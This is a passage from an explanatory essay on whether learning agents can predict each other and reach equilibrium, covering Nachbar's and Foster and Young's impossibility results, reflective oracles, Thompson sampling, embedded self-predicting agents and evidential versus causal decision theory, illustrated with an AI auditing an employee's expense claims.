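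Including every possible strategy fails for a different reason. For any method an AI uses to forecast padding, some strategy pads whenever the forecast is 50% or less and is honest whenever it is higher, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. A person with this strategy behaves like Scriven's contrarian but doesn't need to see the forecast, because her strategy happens to do the opposite of what the AI predicts. The calibrated public forecasts described earlier can stay calibrated against such a person only because their errors cancel out on average.

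Nachbar claims only that keeping an open mind isn't enough to make learning succeed. He later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003). But *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players can reach equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play, even if they can't learn every possible strategy. This weaker requirement can hold in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. With the two shared folders, the person and the assistant could therefore learn to predict each other if they start with suitable beliefs.

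### When the players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result that applies to any method of learning from observed actions and doesn't depend on lists of strategies. In their example, the winner of each round of matching pennies gets an ice cream, a milkshake, a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Each player knows how much they like each treat, but not how much the other player likes it.

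A player is willing to choose at random only if heads and tails have the same expected value to her. That requires her forecast of the other player to equal one exact number, which depends on her tastes. Her forecast depends on what she has seen, and only a finite number of histories are possible after ten rounds, so she has a finite number of possible forecasts. If her tastes could lie anywhere within a continuous range, the probability that one of those forecasts equals that number is zero. She therefore always has a definite preference, and so does her opponent.

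If both players now had accurate forecasts, each would know which side the other was about to show. One of them would then knowingly choose to lose, which a rational player wouldn't do. So in every round, at least one of them must be forecasting badly. This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, in games where one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. They measure prediction by its average error over time, so a player who never learns to predict the other may still forecast accurately in some rounds.

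This is consistent with Harsanyi's solution to the audit, where small differences in payoffs replaced deliberate randomising, because there the AI only has to know that 19.3% of employees pad their claims. An AI that handles the same employee's claims every month is trying to predict her in particular. If she looks only at the current claim, she will almost always have a definite preference about whether to pad it, so a forecast of 19.3% will be far from what she is about to do.

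The problem may not show up in averages. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and responds to that. Nachbar notes that when two players have two actions each, these frequencies always approach those of an equilibrium. In the audit, the employee would pad about a fifth of her claims over time and the AI would audit about a third, although neither chose at random. The yearly totals would look like equilibrium even if her claims followed a pattern that the AI's forecasts kept missing. In some larger games, the frequencies never settle.

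### An oracle that answers at random

In games like these, the grain of truth condition requires a list of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same list. A list of all computer programs doesn't work, because programs that try to predict each other by running each other may never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an *oracle*, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

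Each question has the form "does this program output 1 with probability above *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a contrarian program queries whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The table shows what happens for different probabilities of a yes.

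| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |

Only the middle row is consistent. There, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. The program still does the opposite of every answer it gets, but no answer is false, because the rules allow either answer when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all such programs at once.

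They then use the oracle to build players. To find out which of two actions has the higher expected payoff, each player asks the oracle about a small program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. Calculating that payoff may involve the other player, who is asking a similar question, but neither has to run the other. If the actions are equally good, the oracle can answer at random, which makes the player's choice random.

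In the audit, the oracle's only consistent answers lead to the equilibrium in which the employee pads one time in five and the AI audits one time in three. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. In the game with two shared folders, the choice of oracle would therefore determine which folder both players go to. The players coordinate because they share an oracle, so using one assumes that the equilibrium selection problem is already solved.

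### From one game to a lifetime of learning

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extended this to players who learn over time. Its list contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Such a program can also carry out a best response to beliefs about this list, so that response is on the list too.

The players may not even know what game they are in. An ordinary Bayesian player can then get stuck, because it may judge some actions too dangerous to try and never discover that they are safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*. The player periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. If all players do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016)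 notes that they might not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium. The result depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

Wyeth and colleagues later proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where ordinary Bayesian players know the game but not each other's strategies. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

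This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the list includes random strategies that have no non-random version on it. For example, one strategy does the opposite of the first program on a numbered list in round 1, the opposite of the second in round 2, and so on. Every non-random program has a number, so this strategy differs from each of them in at least one round. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs that could be any real number, while here the payoffs must be numbers that a program can calculate. Some programs on the list never choose an action, and the oracle assigns them one. This gives it enough influence over the players' forecasts to make two actions exactly equal in value. Such exact ties look fragile, although the value of a padded claim isn't known with perfect precision either.

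Wyeth and colleagues also show that suitable strategies are *limit-computable*. An ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that get arbitrarily close to the right answer, but it can't determine how close each one is. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is a simple example. Another program can start with the answer "it never stops", run the given program, and change the answer to "it stops" if it does. The final answer is always right, but as long as the answer is "it never stops", nobody can be sure that it is final.

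### Agents that predict themselves

The players so far choose their own actions without predicting them. At Google, Meulemans and colleagues designed *embedded* agents, which model themselves as part of the world they predict. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. The most general version considers all computable universes and uses a reflective oracle to satisfy the grain of truth condition. Such agents reach consistent predictions of each other, however many layers of belief about each other are involved.

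An agent that predicts itself can use its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents initially give simpler universes a higher probability. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because one description can cover much of both. The agents therefore expect some similarity from the start, without reading each other's code.

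This changes what they do in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. A less certain agent still expects more from cooperating if it thinks the chance of a match is above 5/7. This is the same threshold as for the woman whose choice an AI predicts from a model of her and then copies.

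This way of choosing follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. Causal decision theorists can agree that the copies will choose alike and still reject cooperation, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Defecting scores more whatever the other copy does, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

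Defenders of the evidential view can point out that two copies of an evidential agent get 3 each, while two copies of a causal agent get 1 each. A causal theorist can reply that neither causal copy could have done better by changing only its own choice, since it would have got 0 by cooperating while the other defected. The players designed by Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, so two copies of them would defect. Both kinds of agent can use a reflective oracle to predict each other, so accurate prediction doesn't settle which theory is right.

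Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs matter when the other side is a person, because an AI that overestimated how closely her choices followed its own might cooperate even if she was going to defect anyway.

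### What a real person would add

Nobody can build these agents exactly as the theory describes them, because no computer has a reflective oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes its solution as "purely theoretical", with the hope that computable approximations will lead to practical methods. An employer that used such an approximation to audit claims could not tell how far its current forecasts were from the right ones.

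The theorems also assume that the employee's way of choosing is on the AI's list. If a program could in principle reproduce her behaviour, a list of everything a program could do would plausibly include it. But with a list that long, the AI has to give most entries a tiny probability. Suppose the shortest program that describes how she chooses is 10,000 bits long, and the AI gives it a probability of 2^−10,000. The AI's total error is then at most 10,000 bits. Even if her choices follow a fixed pattern, the AI could predict her first 10,000 claims no better than a coin flip and still be within that limit. At ten claims a year, that would take a thousand years. An AI with records from thousands of other employees would probably learn much faster, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

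Practical systems use much shorter lists. For example, an AI might assume that each employee pads at a fixed rate and estimate that rate from her past claims. That list doesn't include an employee who pads only after a long run without audits, and more data won't add her to it.

The theorems on convergence to equilibrium also assume that the person learns in the same way as the AI and that both use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for people in general, though they speculate that it might make sense for members of a common culture. Without a shared oracle, an ideal AI might still learn to predict an employee whose strategy is on its list, but she might never learn to predict the AI.
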